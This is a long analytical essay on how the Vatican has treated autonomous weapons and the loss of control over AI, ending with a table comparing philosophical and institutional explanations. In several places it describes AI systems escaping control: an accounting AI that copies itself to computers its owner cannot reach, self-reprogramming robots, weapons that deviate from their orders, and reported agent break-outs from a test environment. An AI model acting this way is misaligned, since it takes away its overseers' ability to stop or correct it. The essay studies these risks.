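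They say that no program can guarantee that a robot will never do what its user has forbidden, because of "logical limitations" in the theory of algorithms. They probably had in mind results like Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Turing's result doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular program is safe, so it doesn't make every armed robot unpredictable. The worry applies better to systems that learn, because nobody wrote the rules they follow.

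The same paper describes something close to passive loss of control. Military machines may act so fast and perform so impressively that political leaders leave more and more decisions to them, until "the decider decides not to decide anymore".

The mission's working paper of April 2016, in the same collection, gives the most exact account of control as capacity. Its authors say that control over a partly autonomous robot can be significant if three conditions hold:

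- A person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time.
- People know everything about the place where the robot operates, including who and what is there and what could happen.
- People know all the ways in which the robot might behave.

An AI agent with access to the open internet meets neither of the last two conditions.

The paper's best example is a hypothetical unarmed robot that enters a nuclear power plant to make repairs. Its task is useful and its working area is well marked, but it can reprogram itself, so nobody can predict what it will do. The paper argues that such a machine may be dangerous even without weapons, and that people must make sure it won't take actions they "condemn or dread". The paper also warns that an armed robot that learns could redefine its own objectives. A computer scientist could use the nuclear plant example unchanged to explain loss of control.

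Two members of the mission, Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, express both the denial and the fear in their editorial for the collection. They write that a machine is a set of circuits, and that "this material system can never become a truly morally responsible agent". Their reason resembles the Thomist argument from matter more closely than anything in *Antiqua et Nova*'s list of AI's limits does. Yet they also write that machines which learn without supervision carry an "intrinsic risk" of deviating from the objectives their commanders set. They call the result a "loss or dilution of responsibility", which is a strange description of a weapon that has stopped following its orders, because the more urgent problem would be stopping it.

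Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, returned to the question of authorization. Glatz reports in *Vatican official* that Jurkovič warned in 2018 of warfare "becoming more detached from human agency". The following March, according to CatholicPhilly's *Autonomous weapons systems threaten peace, says Vatican official* (2019), he criticised weapons that can kill without moral deliberation and asked how they could respond to "the dictates of public conscience". That phrase comes from the Martens Clause, which gives people some protection in war where no specific rule applies. The legal scholar Mauri, who has studied the Holy See's position, thinks the clause could give legal force to the moral objection to autonomous killing.

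In August 2021 the mission raised unpredictability again. It warned that weapons might make mistakes after learning from too little data. Arocho (2021) quotes its more serious warning that a self-learning weapon might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants "in order to maximize efficiency". This warning contains much of the argument from optimization. For example, a weapon scored on how quickly an enemy unit stops fighting might destroy the village that feeds the unit, because that is the quickest way to end the fighting.

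Both kinds of control appear in a December 2021 statement by Monsignor John Putzer to the convention's members, reported in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021). He said that autonomous weapons "could never 'understand' the meaning of their actions", so he wanted human supervision to be adequate, meaningful and consistent. By "consistent" he meant that a weapon must never have "the capacity to contradict" the main purpose a human authority has given it.

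Putzer wanted a weapon that could not deviate, which is a stronger requirement than an off switch for stopping one that already has. The bishops of England and Wales repeat this requirement in *The Church’s call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, and also say that a weapon cannot truly "think, feel, decide or be accountable". They evidently saw no conflict between denying that a machine decides anything and fearing that it might go against its operator.

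### From Francis's plea to *Magnifica Humanitas*

By 2021 the Holy See was asking for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and a moratorium on developing and using them until governments had concluded one. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who runs the Vatican's relations with states, made the same request to the UN in September 2023, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023).

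In June 2024, Pope Francis (2024) asked the leaders of the G7, in *An exciting and fearsome tool*, to reconsider the development of autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use. He continued, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Thomists deny that a machine can choose anything, so they have to read this as an instruction to people not to let a machine's output determine who dies. On that reading, Francis was talking about authorization, though he also asked for "ever greater and proper human control", which could include the ability to stop a weapon. In August, Balestrero (2024) put the same appeal to the UN's experts in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*.

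*Antiqua et Nova* brought the plea into a Church teaching document in January 2025. In paragraph 99 it warns that weapons operated from a distance make people feel less responsible for the destruction they cause. It adds that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, and so less likely to be a last resort, and could multiply the instruments of war beyond "the scope of human oversight". The concern here seems to be an arms race more than losing control of an individual weapon. Paragraph 100 briefly repeats Tomasi's argument that the weapons are a grave concern because they lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision ...", and quotes Francis's sentence about machines and human life. Neither paragraph mentions self-learning or unpredictable behaviour, although the mission in Geneva had written about both. Human survival comes up only in the next paragraph, which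 extends the warning to machines capable of mass destruction.

Vatican diplomats used almost the same words at a UN debate on AI, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*. In May the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York supported concluding a treaty by 2026 and said that decisions over life and death must remain under meaningful human control. In October the Holy See Mission (2025) said such decisions "must not be surrendered to machines", and compared autonomous weapons with landmines, which anyone can set off by accident.

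Landmines are a good comparison. The soldier who buries a mine does not choose its victim and may be far away or dead when it explodes, so the mine is under neither kind of control. People fear mines even though they know that mines understand nothing.

The Holy See renewed its call for a moratorium in February 2026, saying that humanity was at "a critical juncture", according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). The month before, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had circulated a memo to the armed forces as part of a policy to speed up military AI.

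Leo XIV set out the Church's requirements in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that May. He wants traceable lethal decisions and "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The US bishops' conference (USCCB) summarises paragraph 200 as also requiring countries to build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

Traceability belongs with authorization, because it lets investigators find out afterwards who ordered a strike, even if nobody could have stopped it. "Self-aware and responsible" seems to describe the person in charge. An officer who approves forty targets in an hour because a program suggested them has authorized every strike, but with little awareness of what she was doing. "Effective" is the word that requires capacity, since nobody effectively controls a weapon they cannot stop. An engineer would still need a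 way to check for effective control, and the three conditions in the 2016 working paper would be a good start.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more explicit on this point. In *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), which compares its position with the encyclical's, the ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating the laws of war, including unpredictable ones, and for strict regulation of the rest. It takes the encyclical's central objection to be that autonomous weapons treat a person as a thing to process. That objection would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon.

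### Where the treaty talks stand

A review conference of the convention ended in Geneva in November without a mandate to negotiate the treaty that the Holy See wanted by 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Their agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

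The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can delay all the others. In 2014 Tomasi urged states to act before the weapons spread, citing the convention's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. States adopted that protocol in 1995, before any army had made such lasers a regular weapon. It may already be too late for such an early ban on autonomous weapons. According to a UN report quoted by the bishops of England and Wales, forces in Libya used weapons programmed to attack without any data link to their operators.

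### Whether the alarm covers systems that escape

The campaign is evidence against a simple causal link between denying that machines think and ignoring their danger. For thirteen years the Holy See's diplomats have asked governments to restrain autonomous weapons because, they say, machines cannot make moral judgments. Their main argument against such a weapon would be weaker if they believed it could understand and judge.

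But the case is in some respects an easier test than a machine that looks harmless would be. Weapons are obviously dangerous, so nobody is likely to overlook the danger of an armed drone just because it has no intellect. Vatican diplomats have also long opposed new weapons, and the Holy See might have campaigned against these whatever it thought about machine minds.

Suppose an army has a weapon that kills only people who fit the description its commanders gave it, and that stops whenever they tell it to. Tomasi's 2014 argument still applies to this weapon, because nobody has judged whether each person it kills should die. Now suppose a company uses an AI system to manage its accounts, and the system copies itself to computers the company cannot reach. Nobody has asked the system to decide whether anyone lives or dies, so the argument against delegating lethal decisions gives no reason to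 worry about it, at least until it does something that could kill.

The remedies differ too. Requiring an officer to approve every target would satisfy someone who cared only about authorization, but it would do nothing about the accounting system. Nor would it help with a weapon if the software gave the officer false information about the target.

The mission's papers of 2015 and 2016 do apply to the accounting system, because they cover whether people can predict a machine and switch it off. So Catholic diplomats have taken up the question of capacity while still denying that machines understand. But these technical submissions had few readers outside Geneva. Francis's speech to the G7 and *Antiqua et Nova* reached far more people, and on autonomous weapons both rely mainly on the argument about moral judgment. A Catholic who knew only those two texts on the subject would learn that a machine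 must not decide to kill, but might never consider what to do about a machine that nobody can stop.

### Catholic ethicists and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Catholic scholars applied the Church's teaching on these weapons in an American court in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump told government agencies to stop working with the company. According to Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026), the government also designated it a "supply chain risk", a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, in California and Washington.

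On 13 March fourteen Catholic moral theologians, philosophers and ethicists filed a brief in the California case as friends of the court, offering an opinion without being a party. They wrote that Anthropic "was acting as a responsible and moral corporate citizen", according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. McKeown's *Catholic ethicists file amicus brief backing Anthropic in Pentagon dispute* reports that they based their support for the company's refusal on Church teaching.

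Their argument against the weapons was about authorization. Santa Clara University's *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown* quotes them as saying that autonomous weapons "problematically obscure human agency" and shift responsibility from human decision-makers to machines. One of the fourteen, Brian Patrick Green, also cares about capacity, as his fear of a "values lock-in" shows, but only authorization was at issue in the lawsuit.

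The courts have since disagreed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld a parallel designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The government was worried about capacity too, but it feared that the company might interfere with a model the military relied on, whereas an escaped model would be outside the control of both the company and the military.

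## Institutional and other explanations of the Vatican's priorities

The Holy See campaigned against new weapons long before it said anything about AI, so its stand on autonomous weapons may owe as much to habit as to any theory of the intellect. Its other priorities may have similarly ordinary causes. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes at length about work and inequality and never mentions AGI. Critics have blamed this on his denial that machines understand, but someone who knew nothing about Aquinas could have predicted much of it from what popes usually write about, whom Vatican officials talk to, and what those officials can check for themselves.

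### What social encyclicals are usually about

Modern Catholic social teaching began in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers. According to Fox Business' *Pope Leo*, a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025, Cardinal James Gibbons of Baltimore had told Leo XIII about the hardships of American factory workers and warned that communists would step in if the Church did not help. Leo XIII backed trade unions and living wages, defended private property, and compared the power of a few rich men over the poor to slavery. According to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age*, Cardinal Michael Czerny, who coordinates the Vatican's work on AI, used the same comparison in November 2026 when he warned of "new forms of slavery".

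A pope writing in this tradition asks who is losing work, who is poor and who has too much power. The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work* lists mass unemployment, technology in the hands of a few, and discriminatory algorithms among the dangers described in Leo XIV's encyclical. The first two would have been familiar to Leo XIII.

In December 2025, five months before the encyclical appeared, Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* reported that Leo was expected to model it on *Rerum Novarum* and to concentrate on child safety, lost jobs and damaged relationships rather than existential risk. The article didn't mention the philosophy of mind, yet its prediction was largely right. Its sources were in touch with the Vatican, though, so they may have known what was in the drafts.

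Catholic teaching has addressed threats to everyone's survival, including nuclear weapons in John XXIII's 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris* and the destruction of nature in Francis's *Laudato Si'*. But Wiaterek points out in *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI* that *Pacem in Terris* came about twenty years after the Manhattan Project. Popes have tended to write about such dangers once they exist, which would be a problem if the danger were an AI system that nobody could stop.

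The Vatican's experience of disarmament has also shaped how Leo talks about AI. Science Friday's *Pope Leo’s encyclical on AI, and the Vatican science advisors* (2026) plays a recording in which he says that artificial intelligence "needs to be disarmed" and that he chose the strong word deliberately. Earlier that month, he had told students and staff at Rome's La Sapienza University that investment in AI and high-tech weapons was driving the world into a "spiral of annihilation", according to *Pope Leo launches an AI commission* (Gioino, 2026). The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* discusses existential risk under the heading of war. The Vatican might well see the danger this way because it has experienced arms-control diplomats and few software engineers.

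### Ten years of meetings with technology firms

Vatican officials have heard about AI mainly from the people who build it. In 2016 some Silicon Valley executives, including LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, approached the French Dominican Éric Salobir at a conference in California and asked how to contact the Vatican. Bishop Paul Tighe, now second in command at the Dicastery for Culture and Education, told The Irish Times that the executives "wanted to alert us to something that was coming". The two sides met in a Dominican library in Rome next to the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva, and have met privately every year since in what they call the Minerva Dialogues. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, have taken part.

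At first they talked mostly about the promise of digital technology, then about political polarisation, and later about coming breakthroughs in AI. Tighe remembers a presentation on how AI could improve diagnosis and tailor treatment to each patient. It struck him that unless health systems became fairer, this would be "great for some" and worsen inequality, a problem Catholic social teaching had prepared him to notice. An AI safety researcher at the same presentation might have asked what else such a system could do.

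Other contacts developed alongside the Dialogues. In September 2019 Hoffman joined executives from Facebook and Mozilla at a three-day Vatican conference on making the digital world more moral (Fortune, 2019). Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest who used to work in technology, told Crux (2026) that there had been "small, one-on-one talks" with several companies for seven to nine years.

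The Rome Call for AI Ethics came out of one of these contacts. Early in 2019 Microsoft asked Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then head of the Pontifical Academy for Life, to meet its president, Brad Smith. Paglia told the Wall Street Journal that people in his office suspected Smith of wanting "the Vatican's stamp of approval", perhaps to help sales. He agreed to the meeting anyway, and the two got on so well that they laid the groundwork for the Call together. Cisco later joined Microsoft and IBM in signing it, but Google and OpenAI had not signed as of June 2025, according to Fox Business. AI and Faith's *The Engagements of Silicon Valley with the Vatican* recounts that leaders of many other religions endorsed the principles in Hiroshima in 2024.

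A company helped start the project, so it is unsurprising that the six principles are ones a company can promise to follow while it keeps building AI. None of them prohibits any particular kind of AI system. The Call therefore leaves out loss of control without relying on any claim about whether machines understand.

Still, these meetings exposed the Vatican to large predictions about AI. Tighe recalls technologists saying that it would "raise questions about the future of humanity". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, was among the executives who met Francis. The meetings may explain why the Vatican took up AI early and why it prefers dialogue, but they can't fully explain why it has said so little about losing control of AI.

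### Lobbying before the encyclical

People with quite different aims tried to influence the encyclical before its release. Politico's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026), the original account of the corporate effort, describes a "quiet lobbying push" through embassy events, small meetings and Catholic intermediaries. Océane Herrero based the article on interviews with seven people.

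On 29 April Salobir took representatives of Google, Amazon and Meta to meet Leo briefly. They then spent hours at the French embassy to the Holy See with Paolo Ruffini, the Vatican's head of communications. They discussed child protection and then how AI affects human relationships, and one participant called the tone "more humanist than theological". Salobir also chairs the executive committee of a foundation whose members include Google and Palantir. In early May the American embassy held events on AI and work, where Tighe talked with George Osborne, the former British finance minister who now manages OpenAI's relations with governments, about the risk that AI would deepen inequality.

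These last meetings probably changed little, because Leo signed the encyclical in mid-May. Earlier meetings had more time to influence the Vatican, but it kept asking for binding rules. Fox Business reports that some technology executives hoped to avoid a binding treaty on AI and that many companies preferred voluntary guidelines. Leo also criticised AI companies repeatedly in the encyclical, as Fortune (2026) noted, even though he had invited a co-founder of Anthropic to help present it.

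Lobbyists can also influence which subjects come up. The meetings Politico describes were about children, relationships, work and inequality, all of which are prominent in the encyclical. But Church officials already cared about these subjects, so the companies may have talked about what their hosts wanted to discuss.

John-Clark Levin, who works for the futurist Ray Kurzweil's research company, wanted the Vatican to discuss AGI. By late 2025 he had assembled a loose network of about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests. *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, Hart's article for The Verge, reports that they meet online to plan how to get the Vatican to take AI's more extreme possibilities seriously. "AGI-pilling" is Silicon Valley slang for convincing someone that AGI is possible and may come soon.

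Levin asks for a formal scientific consultation on AGI, probably under the Pontifical Academy of Sciences or the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, similar to Francis's consultation with scientists on climate change. Levin says he is not proposing any change in theology. He also wants the Vatican to study AGI as a subject in itself, because he thinks treating it as one more AI issue is like trying to understand the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny.

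In November 2025 Levin organised a dinner and a seminar on AGI alongside a Catholic technology conference in Rome. The dinner was oversubscribed. A seminar guest gave him a spare place at a papal audience, but Vatican staff merged two groups and Levin lost his chance to speak to Pope Leo. He gave a letter to one of the pope's secretaries instead.

Levin's reception at the Vatican is some evidence against the philosophical explanation. He told Hart that nobody there had called AGI impossible or heretical. If Thomist objections were the main obstacle, at least one or two priests would probably have raised them. But Levin was trying to build support and had reason to sound encouraged, and people in Rome may have been polite to him without agreeing. The encyclical that followed did not mention AGI.

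Levin also told Hart that technology companies were flooding into the Vatican to promote their own priorities. Hart found this credible but hard to verify, because the meetings are secret. The secrecy also makes it hard to say how much either side achieved.

### Who could check a forecast

Even a sympathetic official would have had trouble judging whether Levin was right. Joanna Wiaterek, who writes about AI governance, argues in her 2026 proposal that the Vatican has no independent way to assess what the most advanced systems can do. She estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide have real insight into them, and most work for companies with money at stake. The companies already have better models by the time the public sees one.

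Wiaterek proposes a standing request for information, open to anyone. Former employees of AI companies could contribute, as could teachers and doctors who see AI's effects and people who cannot afford to travel to Rome. The Vatican would publish the submissions and keep updating them while the pope prepared a document. She thinks companies that claim to be responsible would be embarrassed to ignore a papal request. She admits they would still hold back secrets and try to present themselves well, so the Vatican would learn more than it does now but still depend on what others told it.

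The Vatican has scientific advisers in its pontifical academies. Marcelo Suárez-Orozco, an anthropologist in the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, told Science Friday that the academies' members come from all religions and include many Nobel laureates. But he also said he doesn't "get to lobby", because the academies respond to the pope's concerns. If a pope doesn't ask about AGI, his scientists may never give him a considered view of it. Suárez-Orozco led discussions of AI at the academy, and the disputes he remembers were about whether AI would assist or replace people and how it would spread through industry, government and schools.

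The Vatican's lack of expertise explains its priorities less well than it used to. The International AI Safety Report, which discusses loss of control, has been public since January 2025. In June 2026 a Vatican diplomat called for a "rigorous assessment" of AI as the UN's scientific panel prepared to present its work, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*. The Vatican could cite the panel's September findings on the July break-ins without having its own laboratory.

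Officials might still hesitate because a failed prediction would embarrass the Church for a long time. "Encyclicals are, in any case, texts meant to last," someone close to the Vatican told Politico, adding that the Church never recants what it has written. William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, who wants the Church to denounce superintelligence, accepts this as a reason for its hesitation. Galileo's case also gives officials an old example of what can go wrong when the Church rules on a scientific question. Inquisitors made him renounce his astronomy in 1633, in the same complex of buildings where the Minerva Dialogues began.

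Fear of making a failed forecast fits the cautious wording of *Antiqua et Nova*, which calls AGI "a hypothetical form of AI" and attributes the optimism about it to some scientists and futurists (quoted in Willison 2025). But a pope can warn about a danger without predicting it. He could say that nobody should build a system they may be unable to stop, and this would be true even if nobody ever built one. The fear of a failed forecast is therefore a good reason to avoid giving a date for AGI, but a weaker reason to leave AGI out.

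### The commission of May 2026

Until 2026 no single body coordinated the Vatican's work on AI. On 3 May Leo approved an Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the Vatican announced it on 16 May, the day after he signed the encyclical. The Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), the founding text, names seven members. Four are the dicasteries for integral human development (Czerny's), for doctrine, for culture and education, and for communication. The other three are the papal academies for bioethics (the Academy for Life), the natural sciences and the social sciences.

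Czerny's department coordinates the commission for one year, which can be renewed. Its task is to help the members share information about their AI projects, including policies on how the Holy See uses AI. The founding text does not give anyone the task of assessing advanced systems.

At the commission's first meeting on 17 June, members described their existing work and considered mapping the Vatican's AI initiatives, collecting themes, and writing guidelines for using AI inside the Holy See (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, 2026). The Vatican already had some internal rules. Gioino reports that since January 2025 it has required people to disclose AI-generated content and has had a five-member committee to check compliance.

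In a December interview, reported in Spanish in InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026), Czerny said of the Vatican's AI commission, "We are just getting started." The commission now meets about once a month and plans a website. Czerny listed its aims as coordinating the Vatican's work, helping to draft guidelines, and talking with people interested in the encyclical. He hopes to offer guidelines to dioceses and parishes as well as the Holy See, so that priests and lay people use AI well. None of the aims he listed concerned AI systems that escape, although AI agents had broken out of OpenAI's test environment five months earlier.

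Leo approved the commission too late for it to have shaped the encyclical, but the commission's design fits an institutional explanation of what the Vatican does next. A department responsible for poverty, migration and work leads the commission. The Secretariat of State, which handles the Holy See's diplomacy and therefore its campaign against autonomous weapons, attends only as an observer.

### Providence and the Second Coming

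Some people suspect a theological reason for the Vatican's silence. Christians believe that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, which seems to require that some people still be alive. If so, humanity cannot die out first, and a Catholic could put the probability of extinction at zero without knowing anything about AI. A more general trust in providence might have a similar effect, since believers could expect a God who governs history to prevent extinction.

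Pope Leo expects the Second Coming, yet he warns in paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that nuclear weapons can destroy all of humanity. The encyclical does not mention extinction by AI, but if his belief had made human extinction unthinkable, he would have left out the nuclear warning too.

A believer might reply that nuclear bombs could kill everyone but that God will not allow it. That position is consistent, but popes have kept asking for disarmament, so in practice this belief has not led them to neglect the danger. Aquinas taught that providence usually works through created causes, including human precautions, so someone who trusts God still has reason to take them.

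The belief would also not rule out most of the danger. People could permanently lose control of AI and survive, or a catastrophe could kill billions and still leave enough people to be judged. Belief in Providence may reassure some Catholics about AI, but it does not explain why a pope would treat AI and nuclear weapons differently. A simpler explanation is that nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, whereas an AI system that could destroy humanity has only been predicted.

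### Comparing the predictions

If philosophy drives Catholic priorities, people who deny that AI understands should dismiss the risk of losing control of it, and documents that rank the dangers should cite that denial as a reason for their ranking. If institutions drive Catholic priorities, a document's priorities should depend on which body drafted it, whom that body consulted and what campaigns it had already run. The table scores ten authors and documents, with a dash where an explanation makes no clear prediction.

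| Author or document | Denial | On loss of control | Philosophy | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa | AI has no intellect or will | Dismisses it | Right | – |
| Fowler | AI does not perceive reality | Dismisses a takeover | Right | – |
| Augros | AI has no intellect or will | Counts it as a danger | Wrong | – |
| Benanti | AI has no wisdom or soul | Condemns uncontrollable systems | Wrong | Right: works with AI scientists |
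| Green | AI has no true agency | Fears it | Wrong | Right: belongs to an AI safety network |
| Rome Call (2020) | None | Does not discuss it | – | Right: drawn up with companies |
| Holy See's Geneva papers (2015–16) | AI cannot be a moral agent | Warn of it | Wrong | Right: disarmament diplomats |
| *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) | AI cannot think | Warns of it, ranks misuse higher | Wrong | Partly: puts extinction under war |
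| *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) | None where it discusses AGI | Warns of it | – | Right: a study of transhumanism |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) | AI does not understand | Omits AGI and extinction by AI | Right | Right: a social encyclical |

The philosophical explanation's first prediction holds in three of eight cases. The second can be tested only against *Antiqua et Nova*, the one document that openly ranks misuse against more speculative dangers, and it does not base that ranking on the denial that AI understands.

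The institutional explanation fits six of the seven cases and partly fits the other, but that score is too generous because anyone who already knows what an author thinks can find something in the author's background to account for it. If Leo had written ten pages on AGI, his advisers would have seemed the obvious explanation, since Benanti had called for a ban on uncontrolled superintelligence. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Benanti may have joined the AI scientists because he already shared their fears.

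The scores also depend on which cases one includes. Adding the First Things essay and the article on the Syro-Malabar church's website, which both dismiss the threat, would raise philosophy's score to five out of ten. But one repeats Fowler's argument and the other cites him, so they are hardly independent evidence.

The sample is small and unrepresentative in other ways. The five individuals all chose to publish on AI, and people who do that are probably more worried about it, or more irritated by other people's worries, than most Catholics. The documents are also not independent. Tighe's department helped to write *Antiqua et Nova* and sponsored the research group Green belongs to. Nobody in the table says that AI understands, so there is no one to compare the deniers with, and these ten cases would not reveal an effect even if the denial made a Catholic twice as likely to dismiss loss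 of control.

These sources suggest that the two explanations apply to different writers. Costa and Fowler, who write as individuals, infer what a machine can't do from what it is. A Vatican text's purpose is a better guide to its contents than its view of machines.

The new commission could provide a better test. Its founding text lets the pope choose a different member to coordinate it after the first year. If he chose the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the commission then began to discuss whether people can stop advanced AI systems, the Church's teaching on the intellect would not have changed. The new coordinator would therefore be the more likely cause, unless another incident like the July break-ins had happened in the meantime.
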